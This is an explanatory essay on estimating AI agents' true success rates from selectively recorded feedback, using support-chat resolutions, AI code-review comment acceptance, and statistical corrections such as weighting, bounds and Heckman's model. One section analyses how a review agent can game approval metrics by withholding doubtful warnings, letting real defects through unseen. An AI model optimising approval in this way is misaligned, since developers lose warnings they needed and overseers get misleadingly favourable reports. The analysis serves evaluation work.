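A customer who contacts the company again about the same problem probably didn't get what they needed the first time. Intercom corrects for this only if the customer reopens the same conversation. evidueMaker (2026) asked other Fin users in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* whether they had measured how often customers came back by email or phone. Nobody in the thread gave a rate.

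One participant suggested that the company export its resolved conversations and its contacts from every other channel, match them by customer, and flag anyone who made contact again within 72 hours, then repeat the count with a seven-day window. Someone would then read a sample of the flagged cases to see whether customers came back about the old problem or a new one.

Suppose that of the 250 customers in the example who left with their problem unsolved, 40 reopen the chat within a week, 60 email or phone, and 150 never come back. Another 30 customers, whose problems the agent solved, return with a new question.

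| Correction | Resolution rate |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Remove customers who reopened the chat | 81% |
| Remove everyone who returned on any channel | 72% |
| Remove only those who returned with the same problem | 75% |
| True rate | 60% |

The most careful version is still 15 points too high because it can't detect customers who gave up. The crude version is closer only because one error partly cancels another. A longer period would catch more failures, such as a billing mistake that appears on the next statement, but it would also catch more unrelated questions.

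Matching returning customers to their earlier chats can be difficult. Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov had no customer identifiers, so they searched for people who began a new chat by complaining that the system had cut them off, then matched each by hand to a chat from the previous hour, confirming 96 cases. Their estimate of 19 percent implies that more than 13,000 chats were closed too early, so the confirmed cases were less than 1 percent of the likely total. The researchers attribute the small number to the labor involved.

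Even a genuine return doesn't prove that the answer was bad. A participant in the Fin thread who had audited a service with about 2,000 conversations a month found only a handful of resolutions in which the customer was still struggling. In most of those, Fin had given a workable answer, but the customer hadn't followed it or didn't like it. This is an informal report from one company, but it shows why the company may need separate labels for the answer and the conversation. The answer can be a good example to copy even if the conversation counts as a failure when the agent estimates how often customers will need a person.

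To learn about customers who never return, the company has to follow up a random selection of silent conversations. In the example, 38 of every 100 silent customers still have their problem. If the company found out what happened to a random 100 of them, its estimate would be near 38 percent, with some random error. But if it asks by email, it is running another survey. Suppose 60 percent of the customers with solved problems reply and only 30 percent of the others do. The company will then hear from about 37 of the first group and 11 of the second, and will estimate a failure rate of 23 percent. It should at least report that 52 people didn't answer, because the failure rate among all 100 could be anywhere from 11 to 63 percent, depending on what happened to them.

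For some requests, the company can check whether the problem was solved without asking the customer. Another participant in the thread pointed out that a customer may leave happy after reading that a refund is on its way, even if the agent's refund request failed. The company can catch this by comparing the conversation with the payment system's records. The same check works for a cancelled subscription or a changed plan. It doesn't work when the agent has only given advice, because the company's systems don't record, for example, whether a customer's printer worked after the agent explained how to set it up.

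## Code reviewers that learn from the comments developers answer

A code reviewer also gives advice, but the code shows what the developer did next. On platforms such as GitHub, a developer proposes a change to a program as a pull request. Reviewers comment on particular lines, the developer revises them, and someone responsible for the project merges the change into the main version or closes the request. AI agents now write many of the comments. GitHub's agent, Copilot, accounts for more than one in five reviews on the platform, according to the company's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

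Several of these agents use developers' responses to past comments to decide what to report in future.

| Signal | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a comment | The developer's reasons | Developers who fix the code without a word leave no reply |
| Thumbs up or down | A quick verdict | Most developers may not bother |
| Flagged problem fixed before merging | What the developer did | The lines may have changed for another reason |
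| Discussion marked resolved | Someone closed it | Closing it doesn't require a fix |
| Pull request merged | The project accepted the whole change | One result covers many comments |
| Human reviewer's comment | A problem the agent missed | It covers only what a person noticed |

CodeRabbit, a widely used review agent, turns developers' replies into lessons it calls learnings. In an example from its documentation, a developer explains that nested error handlers make a login component hard to debug, and the agent stores a rule to prefer early returns with specific error codes. The lesson applies to other pull requests only after the original one merges. This excludes conventions from abandoned work, but also any explanations of why the work was bad.

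When developers ignore a comment, the record is ambiguous, as it is when a customer stops replying in a support chat. If the agent misses a defect, there is no comment to rate or answer, so the miss goes unrecorded. Someone may report the bug months later, but usually nothing links the report to the review. Developers' approval is therefore a selective label, available only for comments the agent posted.

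### A reply to one comment in eleven

For *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 332,693 comments that CodeRabbit left on lines of code in 239 open-source projects between September 2023 and September 2025. Developers replied to 9.3 percent of them. The researchers sorted 297 of these cases by hand and had GPT-5.1 sort the rest.

| Developer's response | Comments | Share of answered comments | Share of all comments |
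|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 11,297 | 36.4% | 3.4% |
| Discussed with colleagues | 2,276 | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| Rejected | 17,500 | 56.3% | 5.3% |
| No reply | 301,620 | – | 90.7% |

The 36.4 percent acceptance rate covers only the 31,073 comments that developers answered. Based on the replies alone, the rate for all 332,693 comments could be anywhere from 3.4 to 94.1 percent. It is 3.4 percent (11,297/332,693) if developers rejected every comment they left unanswered, and 94.1 percent ((11,297 + 301,620)/332,693) if they silently accepted every one.

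An assumption about who replies can narrow the range of possible acceptance rates. A developer who agrees with a comment can fix the code without replying, while one who disagrees may want to explain why. Leaving out the discussions, developers accepted 11,297 of the comments they answered and rejected 17,500, which puts the odds of acceptance at 0.65. If developers are twice as likely to answer a comment they reject, the selection ratio (the reply rate for accepted comments divided by the rate for rejected ones) is 0.5, the true odds are 1.29, and the acceptance rate is 56 percent. If they are twice as likely to answer a comment they accept, the acceptance rate is 24 percent. The study gives no basis for choosing between these two assumptions.

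A rejection doesn't always mean the comment was wrong, either. The researchers told GPT-5.1 to label a reply as a rejection unless the developer agreed, planned to act or called in a colleague, so a developer who only asked CodeRabbit a question could count as rejecting its advice. Of the rejected comments, 42 percent were technically valid, but the developer had chosen a simpler design on purpose or preferred another style. One developer, for example, turned down advice to handle failed requests because the code was a prototype. An agent that recorded this as a false alarm might stop giving the same warning about finished products.

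The acceptance rate among answered comments rose by about half a percentage point a month. Lin and colleagues see this as a sign that CodeRabbit improved. That is plausible, but the rate could also have risen because developers changed which comments they answered.

### One reviewer, several approval rates

GitHub reports much higher figures for Copilot. In a test of a new memory system, 75 percent of developers' feedback on its review comments was positive without the memory and 77 percent with it. The gap with CodeRabbit doesn't show that Copilot's comments are twice as good, because the tools, projects and feedback channels differ. A satisfied developer can give a thumbs-up in a second, while a written reply takes longer and may attract people with an objection. GitHub doesn't give the number of comments that got no reaction, so we can't calculate bounds like those for CodeRabbit.

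The way resolved comments are counted can change which tool looks best. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments in 341 Python projects and counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked its discussion as resolved. In the count that Zhao reports in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, a language model judged whether the developer had dealt with each comment by the time of the merge. Zhao works for Cursor, which makes the review agent Bugbot.

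| Tool | Discussion marked resolved | Dealt with by the merge, in Cursor's count |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 72.9% | 46.7% |
| Cursor | 67.2% | 78.1% |
| Codex | 54.8% | 45.1% |

Copilot is ahead of Cursor on one measure and 31 points behind on the other. Cursor has an interest in the result and had spent months tuning Bugbot to raise this rate.

Whether a discussion is marked resolved is an imperfect sign of whether the developer accepted the comment. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, AI agents had closed 1,627 of the resolved discussions. Developers also act on comments and forget to close them. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments, only 1,056 had any reply. The researchers read 470 of these exchanges. In 114 of them, or 24 percent, the developer had accepted the advice, often with a reply such as "Fixed". In 112 the developer defended a deliberate choice, and in 67 the agent was wrong. These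 proportions may not hold for the 14,596 unresolved comments without replies.

Whether developers resolve a comment also depends on how easy the advice is to follow. They acted on 75.5 percent of comments that included ready-made code and 64.6 percent of those that didn't. About a fifth of Copilot's resolved comments concerned documentation, while 88 percent of Cursor's and Codex's concerned functional defects, which often need larger changes. Some of Copilot's lead may come from suggesting easier changes.

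*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test to comments that proposed replacement code. It counted a suggestion as adopted only if the later code at that line was closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the change survived in the merged version. Developers adopted 16.6 percent of 88,011 AI suggestions and 56.5 percent of 25,673 human ones. The test may have missed cases where a developer fixed the same problem in another way. Human reviewers proposed code in only 21 percent of their conversations, against 57 percent for AI agents, so people may have suggested code mostly when they were confident.

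### How approval teaches a reviewer to stay silent

An agent can raise its approval rate by writing better comments or by leaving out doubtful ones. Suppose a set of pull requests contains 100 defects. The agent could post 40 clear warnings, 36 of them correct, and 60 doubtful ones, 24 of them correct. Each correct warning concerns a different defect, and developers approve the correct warnings and reject the others.

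| Policy | Comments | Approved | Approval rate | Defects caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post every warning | 100 | 60 | 60% | 60 |
| Post only clear warnings | 40 | 36 | 90% | 36 |

The approval rate rises by 30 points while 24 more defects get through, and the stricter agent's log contains no trace of them.

An agent should post a doubtful warning only if the warning's chance of being right exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of catching a defect. The same rule applies to withdrawing trust from a suspect record. If an agent earns one point for a thumbs-up, loses one for a thumbs-down and gets zero for silence, it should post only when it is more than 50 percent sure. But if catching a defect saves ten hours of work and a false alarm wastes 15 minutes, the threshold is 0.25/10.25, or 2.4 percent.

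That calculation treats each false alarm separately, but too many of them can make developers stop reading the agent's comments. *How to Make LLMs Shut Up* (Choi, 2024) describes the early version of a review agent from Greptile, which Choi co-founded. The agent left as many as ten comments on a pull request with 20 changes, and developers started ignoring all of them. Withholding some comments is therefore useful, but approval data can't show how many to withhold.

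Greptile's *Reducing Nitpicks* describes the company's remedy. The agent stops making a type of comment once developers have ignored it three or more times, unless it concerns a critical bug such as a security hole or a memory leak. Taken literally, the rule would silence even a type of comment that developers act on 80 percent of the time, after 15 comments on average. The agent would then get no new evidence about that type of comment, which is the hot-stove effect. The exception for critical bugs helps only if the agent recognizes the bug as critical.

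Atlassian trained a filter for its review agent on more than 53,000 posted comments. The filter predicts whether the developer will change the line a comment refers to, and the agent posts only comments that score above a threshold. With the filter, developers changed the line after 40 to 45 percent of the agent's comments, close to the company's figure of about 45 percent for human reviewers. Atlassian found that earlier, simpler filters had raised precision, the share of posted comments that are useful, but somewhat lowered recall, the share of real problems that the agent reports. The new filter left the number of comments about the same, so the improvement didn't come simply from posting fewer of them. But if the filter scores one kind of warning too low, developers will rarely see such warnings, and retraining on posted comments will do little to correct this.

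Lin and colleagues tested a similar idea on CodeRabbit's comments. Their best model identified 87 percent of the comments that developers rejected, but developers had accepted or discussed 32 percent of the comments it flagged. If developers rejected half of all comments, filtering with this model would also remove about 41 percent of the useful ones.

A team can counter a reviewer's tendency to comment too little by tracking the number of useful comments as well as their share. Kaplan, in *Building a better Bugbot*, reports that from July 2025 to January 2026, the share of Bugbot's reported bugs that developers fixed rose from 52 to over 70 percent. Over the same period, the number of bugs it reported per review rose from 0.4 to 0.7, so the number fixed per review more than doubled. When a new design proved "too cautious", the team changed Bugbot's prompts to encourage more reports. The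 team also tested Bugbot on code in which people had marked the bugs.

Bugbot now writes rules for itself from downvotes, replies and human reviewers' comments on problems it missed. The reviewers' comments are especially valuable because developers can't downvote a warning that Bugbot never posted. Zhao treats bugs that developers left unfixed as false positives, but some were probably real. In Cynthia and colleagues' sample of unresolved discussions, developers had put off the change in 25 cases and accepted a known drawback in another 19.

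Copilot posts no comments in 29 percent of its reviews, which GitHub defends by saying "Silence is better than noise." A silent review is correct only if the change has no defects worth reporting. GitHub can't tell from developers' reactions whether it has any, so the 29 percent is not evidence of missed defects. To find those, GitHub needs something like its internal tests on code with known problems.

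### Defects that the reviewer missed

Researchers can measure missed defects by starting with bugs that people eventually found and tracing them back to the changes that introduced them. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,000 bugs in 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the merge, and the rest were found later. AI agents reviewed the original changes without being told that they contained a bug. The table shows how often the bug was among an agent's top five findings, with a standard prompt that asked only for important problems and with one that asked for a fuller review.

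| Model | Caught by people before merging: standard | Fuller | Found after merging: standard | Fuller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 79.9% | 64.2% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 75.5% | 46.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 71.3% | 49.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 67.4% | 47.8% | 53.0% |

With the standard prompt, all four models did 15 to 23 points worse on bugs found only after merging. A test based only on human reviewers' comments would make the agents look better than they are, because it leaves out the bugs those reviewers missed. Bugs that nobody has found yet appear in neither group.

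The fuller prompt raised detection by four to six points for three of the models, so they had been overlooking or leaving out bugs they could find. Claude Opus 5's detection rate hardly changed. The study didn't count false alarms, so it doesn't show whether the extra comments were worth reading.

The average detection rate over both groups rose from 47.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, to 71.9 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July. Agents did much worse on 800 further tasks from two large private codebases, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project.

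A reviewer can also win approval while missing most defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 174 pull requests, each with one known defect. Language-model judges rated 78.0 percent of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful, but the agent found only 8.1 percent of the known defects. The best agents in the study, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third. Gemini's other comments may have identified real problems, since a pull request can have several. Still, an agent that learned only from such approval would get little feedback about the defects it missed.

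Two other studies measured the share of human reviewers' concerns that the agents also raised. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that current tools identified about 40 percent. That figure seems to combine four tools, because *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports 41.5 percent for the four together and 20 to 32 percent for single tools.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* studied instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work in a project. Three AI reviewers raised only 1.3, 3.2 and 3.9 percent of the concerns that people had raised about these files. They never detected made-up content, and they caught only one of 146 cases where a person had objected that an instruction was trivial or unnecessary. Stored lessons serve much the same purpose as instruction files, so a model that checks its own lessons may miss similar problems.

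### Copilot's memory and its randomized test

Copilot's memory stores facts about a project, each with a reason and references to the lines of code that support it. In GitHub's example, the review agent finds that a version number must be the same in three files and stores that fact with the three locations. If a developer later updates only one of the files, the agent can point out the other two. Copilot's coding agent, which writes pull requests, uses the same memory.

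At the start of a task, the system retrieves the project's most recent memories. GitHub instructs the agent to read the lines a memory cites before relying on it, store a correction if the lines contradict it, and renew the memory's date if it is still accurate and useful. GitHub planted false memories with irrelevant or nonexistent references and reports that the agents consistently found the contradictions.

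Checking memories against the code helps catch false and outdated facts without relying on anyone's approval. But the cited lines can show only whether the three version numbers match, not whether a mismatch would break anything or whether developers would want a warning. The memories also contain no count of successes and failures.

GitHub tested the memory by comparing agents with and without it in developers' everyday work. Developers merged 90 percent of the coding agent's pull requests when it had the memory and 83 percent when it didn't. For the review agent, positive feedback rose from 75 percent without the memory to 77 percent with it.

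Without random assignment, merge rates can be misleading. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45.2 percent of those reviewed only by AI agents and 68.4 percent of those reviewed only by people. AI review may not have caused the gap, because maintainers may review the most promising requests themselves. Random assignment spreads easy and hard tasks, and strict and lenient projects, evenly between the groups, apart from chance differences. GitHub reports a probability below 0.00001 that chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one in its randomized test, which is strong evidence that the memory raised the merge rate.

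A merge still doesn't prove that the code is correct. The memory might help the agent match a project's conventions, which could make people more likely to accept its code even if the code has just as many hidden defects. GitHub doesn't report how often the merged code later needed repair or how long the test ran, so it's unclear whether the benefit would shrink as the memory ages, as it did for the coding agents that Zhang and colleagues tested over 400 steps.

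The result for the review agent is harder to interpret. Random assignment makes the two groups of reviews comparable, but not the comments that developers rated, because the memory can change which comments the agent posts. Suppose developers rate 1,000 comments from the agent without the memory and like 750, or 75 percent. If the memory only made the agent withhold 100 of these, including 57 that developers would have liked, the approval rate would rise to 693 out of 900, or 77 percent. The whole improvement could therefore come from posting fewer comments, and developers would lose 57 useful ones.

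GitHub's offline test provides some evidence against that explanation. The company ran the review agent on past pull requests, with a memory that deliberately included many entries from abandoned work. The memory increased precision by 3 percent and recall by 4 percent. If the agent had merely posted fewer comments, its recall would not have risen.

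## Estimating true success rates from a skewed log

A team can correct a skewed log if it knows how likely successes and failures were to be stored. In the opening example, a success had a 0.9 chance of being stored and a failure had a 0.3 chance, and the store held 540 successes and 120 failures. Dividing 540 by 0.9 gives 600 successes, and dividing 120 by 0.3 gives 400 failures, so the true success rate is 60 percent rather than the 82 percent in the store.

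This is inverse probability weighting. Its general formula is:

estimated success rate = Σ(*y* / *π*) / Σ(1 / *π*)

Both sums run over the stored records. For each record, *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *π* is the probability that such a record reaches the log. Each stored failure counts as 3.3 failures here, because about 2.3 others are missing for every one in the log.

The answer is only as good as the assumed probabilities. The table shows what happens to the same 660 records under different assumptions.

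| Assumed chance for a success | Assumed chance for a failure | Estimated successes | Estimated failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 (correct) | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 600 | 600 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 600 | 300 | 67% |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 1,200 | 800 | 60% |

The estimated success rate depends only on the selection ratio, so halving both probabilities doesn't change it. A team that knows the agent made 1,000 decisions can also check the estimated total, which is wrong in the last three rows. This check doesn't catch every mistake, because assumed probabilities of 0.75 and 0.43 also give a total of about 1,000 decisions but a wrong success rate of 72 percent.

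The team can't work out the probability that a run was saved from the log alone, because knowing that the log holds 30 percent of the failures requires knowing how many failures are missing. It is much better for the team to set the probabilities itself, for example by saving every run longer than ten minutes and a random tenth of the shorter ones. Each saved long run then has a weight of 1 and each saved short run a weight of 10. However, large weights make the estimate less stable, as Nie and colleagues found.

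Weighting also can't correct wrong grades. If a team knows how often its grader passes right and wrong answers, it can use a different formula:

true success rate = (share marked correct − pass rate of wrong answers) / (pass rate of right answers − pass rate of wrong answers)

The database agent that Asadolahi and colleagues tested passed 90 percent of its right answers and 76 percent of its wrong ones. If its true success rate were 68 percent, it would mark 85.5 percent of its answers as correct, and the formula would recover the 68 percent. But a team that put the pass rate for wrong answers at 80 percent instead of 76 would get an estimate of 55 percent. When a grader passes right and wrong answers at similar rates, the formula's divisor is small, so a small error in either rate changes the estimate a lot.

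### Records that had no chance of being there

Inverse probability weighting works only if every kind of case had some chance of reaching the log, a condition statisticians call positivity. A store that never keeps failures violates this condition. It has no failures to weight, so the formula returns a success rate of 100 percent whatever the true rate is.

The team then needs information from outside the store. If it knows that the agent made 1,000 decisions and that the store kept 90 percent of the successes, it can divide the 540 stored successes by 0.9 to get 600, a success rate of 60 percent. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* covers a similar problem, in which analysts have some confirmed positive cases and many unlabeled ones. The chance that a positive case gets labeled can vary. For example, whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on their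 money and how bad their symptoms are. An agent's store may likewise keep most of the easy successes and few of the hard ones, and a single figure of 0.9 would then be wrong for both.

Positivity can also fail inside an agent's memory. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) tries to measure how much each stored memory improves an agent's answers, which requires seeing the agent answer with the memory and without it. An ordinary search always returns the same top results for the same question, so a memory that ranks too low is never tried. On two benchmarks of long conversations, 54 and 67 percent of the memories that the agent needed to answer the questions were never tried for this reason.

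An untested memory gets an estimated value near zero instead of a blank, so a system that deletes low-value memories can't distinguish it from a useless one. When Behnam and Wang deleted memories using estimates of this kind, they kept the needed ones no more often than they would have by chance.

Their remedy is to reserve a few places in the prompt for memories chosen at random. Suppose the agent answers 90 questions, with two reserved places each, and has 32 memories to test. Dividing the 180 places evenly gives each memory five or six trials, while drawing the memories independently would leave about a third of them with fewer than five. Because the system sets each memory's chance of a trial, the weights are exact.

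The estimates improved modestly. Given a needed memory and an unneeded one, they ranked the needed one higher 66 percent of the time, up from 54 percent; guessing would score 50 percent. The old and new estimates were equally good for memories that the ordinary search retrieved, so the gain came from trying memories that it had not retrieved. A memory's value on past questions did not predict its value on new ones, so even a good estimate was a poor guide to what to delete.

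*UpliftMem* (2026) addresses the same problem for whole sets of memories. The agent learns the outcome only for the set it used, and has to run the task again to find out how another set would have done.

### Combining weights with predictions

When the log lists every decision but lacks some of the outcomes, a team can also train a model to predict the missing ones. Doubly robust estimation combines such predictions with inverse probability weighting. It starts from the predicted success rate for all the decisions, then uses the recorded outcomes to correct the predictions:

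estimated success rate = (1/*N*) Σ [*m* + *r*(*y* − *m*)/*π*]

The sum runs over all *N* decisions. For each one, *m* is the predicted chance of success, and *r* is 1 if the log has the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the predictions or the recording probabilities are right.

Suppose an agent patches 500 simple faults with an 80 percent success rate and 500 hard faults with a 40 percent success rate. It records the outcome for 90 percent of the simple faults and 30 percent of the hard ones, whether or not the patch worked. The log then shows 420 successes in 600 recorded outcomes, or 70 percent, although the true rate is 60 percent.

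| Predicted success rate | Assumed chance of recording | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% simple, 40% hard (right) | 60% for all (wrong) | 60% |
| 70% for all (wrong) | 90% simple, 30% hard (right) | 60% |
| 70% for all (wrong) | 60% for all (wrong) | 70% |

The predictions in the middle row add up to 700 successes. The recorded simple faults had 45 more successes than predicted, or 50 after dividing by 0.9. The recorded hard faults had 45 fewer than predicted, or 150 after dividing by 0.3. The corrected total is 700 + 50 − 150 = 600.

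The method works here because the chance of recording depends only on the type of fault, which the log shows for every decision. It fails if recording depends on the outcome, as in the opening example. A model trained on that log would predict an 82 percent chance of success for every decision. The team would see outcomes for 66 percent of decisions, and the formula would return 82 percent. The model's predictions and the estimated chance of recording would both be wrong, even though they fit the available data perfectly.

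Statisticians call the necessary condition missing at random, which means that among decisions with the same recorded features, whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what it was. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* uses a refined estimator of this kind to compare the accuracy and fairness of algorithms. It gets exact answers only by assuming that outcomes are missing at random and that every kind of case has a reasonable chance of being observed. Without any assumption about how cases were selected, it gets a range of possible answers.

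### Heckman's model

The economist James Heckman proposed a way to estimate the effect of selection when it depends on something missing from the file. His model, from the 1970s, has one equation for whether an outcome gets recorded and another for the outcome itself. For an agent's patches, they might be:

recorded if *a* · *x* + *u* > 0

minutes saved = *b* · *x* + *z*

Here *x* stands for the known features of the fault, *a* and *b* are weights to estimate, and *u* and *z* stand for everything else that affects recording and results. If *u* and *z* tend to be high together, patches that went unusually well are more likely to reach the log.

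The model assumes that *u* and *z* jointly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. With *u* scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the average among recorded patches is then

*b* · *x* + *c* × *φ*(*a* · *x*)/*Φ*(*a* · *x*)

where *c* is the covariance of *u* and *z*, *φ* is the height of the bell curve and *Φ* is the area to its left, which equals the chance of recording. If *c* is 5 minutes, the log overstates the time saved by about 4 minutes for a type of fault that gets recorded half the time, and by 1 minute for a type that gets recorded 90 percent of the time. The model looks for this pattern in the data and subtracts it.

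Patches may also look more successful on rarely recorded faults because they do work better on them. If the same features affect both recording and results, analysts can separate this explanation from selective recording only by relying on the assumed shape of the bell curve. They therefore prefer to have a variable that affects recording but not results. For example, if the logging server was down on random nights, the team could compare types of fault that lost many records with types that lost few, knowing that the outages didn't affect the patches.

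Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, show that Heckman's model is a special case of a more general one. They study medical tests, where doctors learn whether a patient has a disease only if they order the test, and suggest two other kinds of outside information. One is the share of the whole population that has the disease. The other is a feature, such as height, that doesn't affect the doctor's decision to test among patients with the same risk. In 200 simulated datasets, either kind generally made the estimates more accurate and less uncertain. They also note that models of yes-or-no outcomes are harder to fit than models of quantities, which matters for agents because their logs mostly record success or failure.

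A team that knows its agent's overall success rate, perhaps from a small audit, could use that rate to estimate success separately for each type of fault.

### Decision makers of differing leniency

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the term selective labels in *The Selective Labels Problem*. They wanted to know whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges, but nobody sees what detained defendants would have done. Their method, contraction, uses the fact that some judges release more people than others. It requires cases to be assigned to judges at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix.

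Suppose a company has two agents that approve or refuse requests to release a code change. The company finds out whether a change works only if the agent approves it. The company randomly assigns 1,000 requests to each agent.

| | Lenient agent | Strict agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 720 |
| Approved and worked | 680 | 700 |
| Approved and failed | 120 | 20 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 200 | 280 |
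| Success rate among approved requests | 85% | 97% |

The company wants to estimate a new agent's failure rate if it approved 60 percent of requests. Contraction starts with the lenient agent's 800 approvals, the largest set of known outcomes. The new agent ranks them by risk, and the company removes the 200 ranked riskiest, leaving 600. If 18 of those failed, the estimated failure rate is 18 in 1,000 requests, or 1.8 percent. The company can compare this with other agents at the same approval rate. It can't test the new agent at approval rates above 80 percent, because the lenient agent approved only 80 percent of requests.

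The estimate also assumes that the new agent would choose its 600 from the lenient agent's approvals. Suppose instead that it would approve 560 of those, 15 of which failed, and 40 that the lenient agent refused. Its failure rate could then be anywhere from 1.5 percent, if all 40 worked, to 5.5 percent, if none did. Contraction becomes less informative as the two agents disagree more.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that reports this kind of range. D'Amour encountered the problem while advising a microloan company. The company had no repayment records for applicants its loan officers had refused but an AI system would have approved. When applicants are randomly assigned to two decision makers, the method can combine the successes among one decision maker's approvals with the failures among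 the other's. This gives a narrower range than using only the more lenient one's approvals.

Under a stronger assumption, differences in leniency can give an exact success rate for all requests, including the refused ones. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, derive a formula that, for two agents with equal numbers of requests, becomes

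success rate = difference in approved successes / difference in approvals

If both agents approved requests at random and 80 percent of all requests would work, the lenient agent would have 640 successes and the strict one 576. Dividing the difference of 64 by the 80 extra approvals gives 80 percent.

For the numbers in the table, the formula returns −25 percent, because the lenient agent approved 80 more requests but had 20 fewer successes. A success rate can't be negative, so the assumption behind the formula must be false here. The formula assumes that the difference in how readily the two agents approve a request is unrelated to the request's chance of working, but the strict agent is better at spotting bad changes. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real cases.

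### Cases that nobody approves

Comparing decision makers does not help with a kind of case that all of them refuse. For example, some defendants, such as those charged with murder, may not be eligible for bail, so there are no outcomes to weight.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) suggests filling these gaps with the experts' judgment. The method trains a model to predict how likely experts are to make the decision that reveals the outcome. If that probability is below a small threshold, such as 5 percent, the method treats the experts' implied prediction as the true outcome. Inverse probability weighting can then handle the remaining cases, provided the data include everything that affected both the decision and the outcome.

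They tried this on calls to a child abuse hotline, where staff decide which reports to investigate. On the real data it made no difference to overall performance, probably because there were few calls that staff almost always dismissed. The researchers then altered the data to include many such calls, which staff were right to dismiss. A model trained only on investigated calls now did badly on the dismissed ones, and adding the filled-in outcomes corrected this. Testing only on investigated calls didn't reveal the problem.

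The approach assumes that experts who agree are right. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that experts may instead share a bias or a false belief, and that the observed data alone usually can't show which is true. Their method estimates whether a prediction of the experts' choice rests on many experts' past decisions or only a few, but this doesn't rule out errors that many experts share.

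The assumption is riskier for AI agents. If an agent has stopped patching payroll jobs after two early failures, its refusals are consistent. Filling in "the patch would have failed" for each refused job would then count the hot-stove effect as evidence that patching fails. Several copies of one model would agree for the same reason. Even different models can share mistakes, as Asadolahi and colleagues saw when three judges agreed on wrong answers.

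The way analysts fill in missing outcomes can change a model's predictions more than the type of model they choose. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) found this when it compared five methods of filling in defendants' unknown outcomes.

### Bounds that need no assumptions about the missing cases

If a team has no good reason to believe any of these assumptions, it can still calculate the lowest and highest success rates that fit the log. Let *c* now be the share of all decisions with a recorded outcome and *q* the success rate among them. The true rate *p* must satisfy

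*cq* ≤ *p* ≤ *cq* + (1 − *c*)

The lower bound counts every missing outcome as a failure, and the upper bound counts every one as a success. In the opening example, *c* is 0.66 and *cq* is 0.54, so the true rate lies between 54 and 88 percent. The range is as wide as the share of missing outcomes. Only 9 percent of CodeRabbit's comments got replies, so the range there was 91 points. Collecting more records with the same coverage doesn't narrow the range.

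A range can still be enough for a decision. In the opening example, a patch that works saves an hour and one that fails wastes two, so patching saves time on average only if it works more than 67 percent of the time. A range of 70 to 90 percent would be enough to justify patching, but the actual range of 54 to 88 percent includes rates below 67 percent. The team therefore needs to check some of the missing outcomes before it relies on the agent's patches.

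Weak assumptions can narrow the range. If the team is sure that successes were at least as likely to reach the store as failures, the true rate can't be above the store's 82 percent. If it also assumes that successes were at most twice as likely, the range shrinks to between 69 and 82 percent. That range would justify patching, but it excludes the true rate of 60 percent because successes were three times as likely to be stored.

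Comparing two decision makers' records can also narrow the range without such assumptions. For the agents that review code changes, the success rate for all requests is between 68 and 88 percent according to the lenient agent's record, and between 70 and 98 percent according to the strict agent's. The company assigned the requests at random, so both ranges apply to the same mix of requests, apart from chance differences. Chen and colleagues prove that the best possible range runs from the higher of the lower bounds to the lower of the upper bounds, which here is 70 to 88 percent. The success rate among all approved requests is 91 percent, which is above this range, so the raw log overstates the true rate in this case.

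Chen and colleagues also used such bounds to train models that predict loan repayment. They simulated ten loan officers to hide some of the known outcomes of 10,459 home loan applications. The models trained on the bounds did better than those trained on the exact formula, even when the formula's assumption was true. The researchers think this is because the formula divides one uncertain estimate by another.

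### Three wins out of three

Even a complete log can mislead if it is short. A method that succeeded in all three of its trials has an observed success rate of 100 percent, but few people would expect it to work every time. Bayesian updating combines the results with a prior, which describes what success rates seemed plausible before the trials.

For success rates, the usual prior is a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), which acts roughly like *a* earlier successes and *b* earlier failures. After *w* successes and *l* failures, it becomes Beta(*a* + *w*, *b* + *l*), and the estimated success rate is

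(*a* + *w*) / (*a* + *b* + *w* + *l*)

Beta(1, 1) treats all success rates as equally likely at the start. After three wins, it becomes Beta(4, 1), with an estimate of 4/5, or 80 percent. There is a 95 percent chance that the true rate lies between 40 and 99 percent, so the agent has learned little. If similar methods have worked about 60 percent of the time, Beta(6, 4) may be a better prior, which gives an estimate of 9/13, or 69 percent, after the same three wins.

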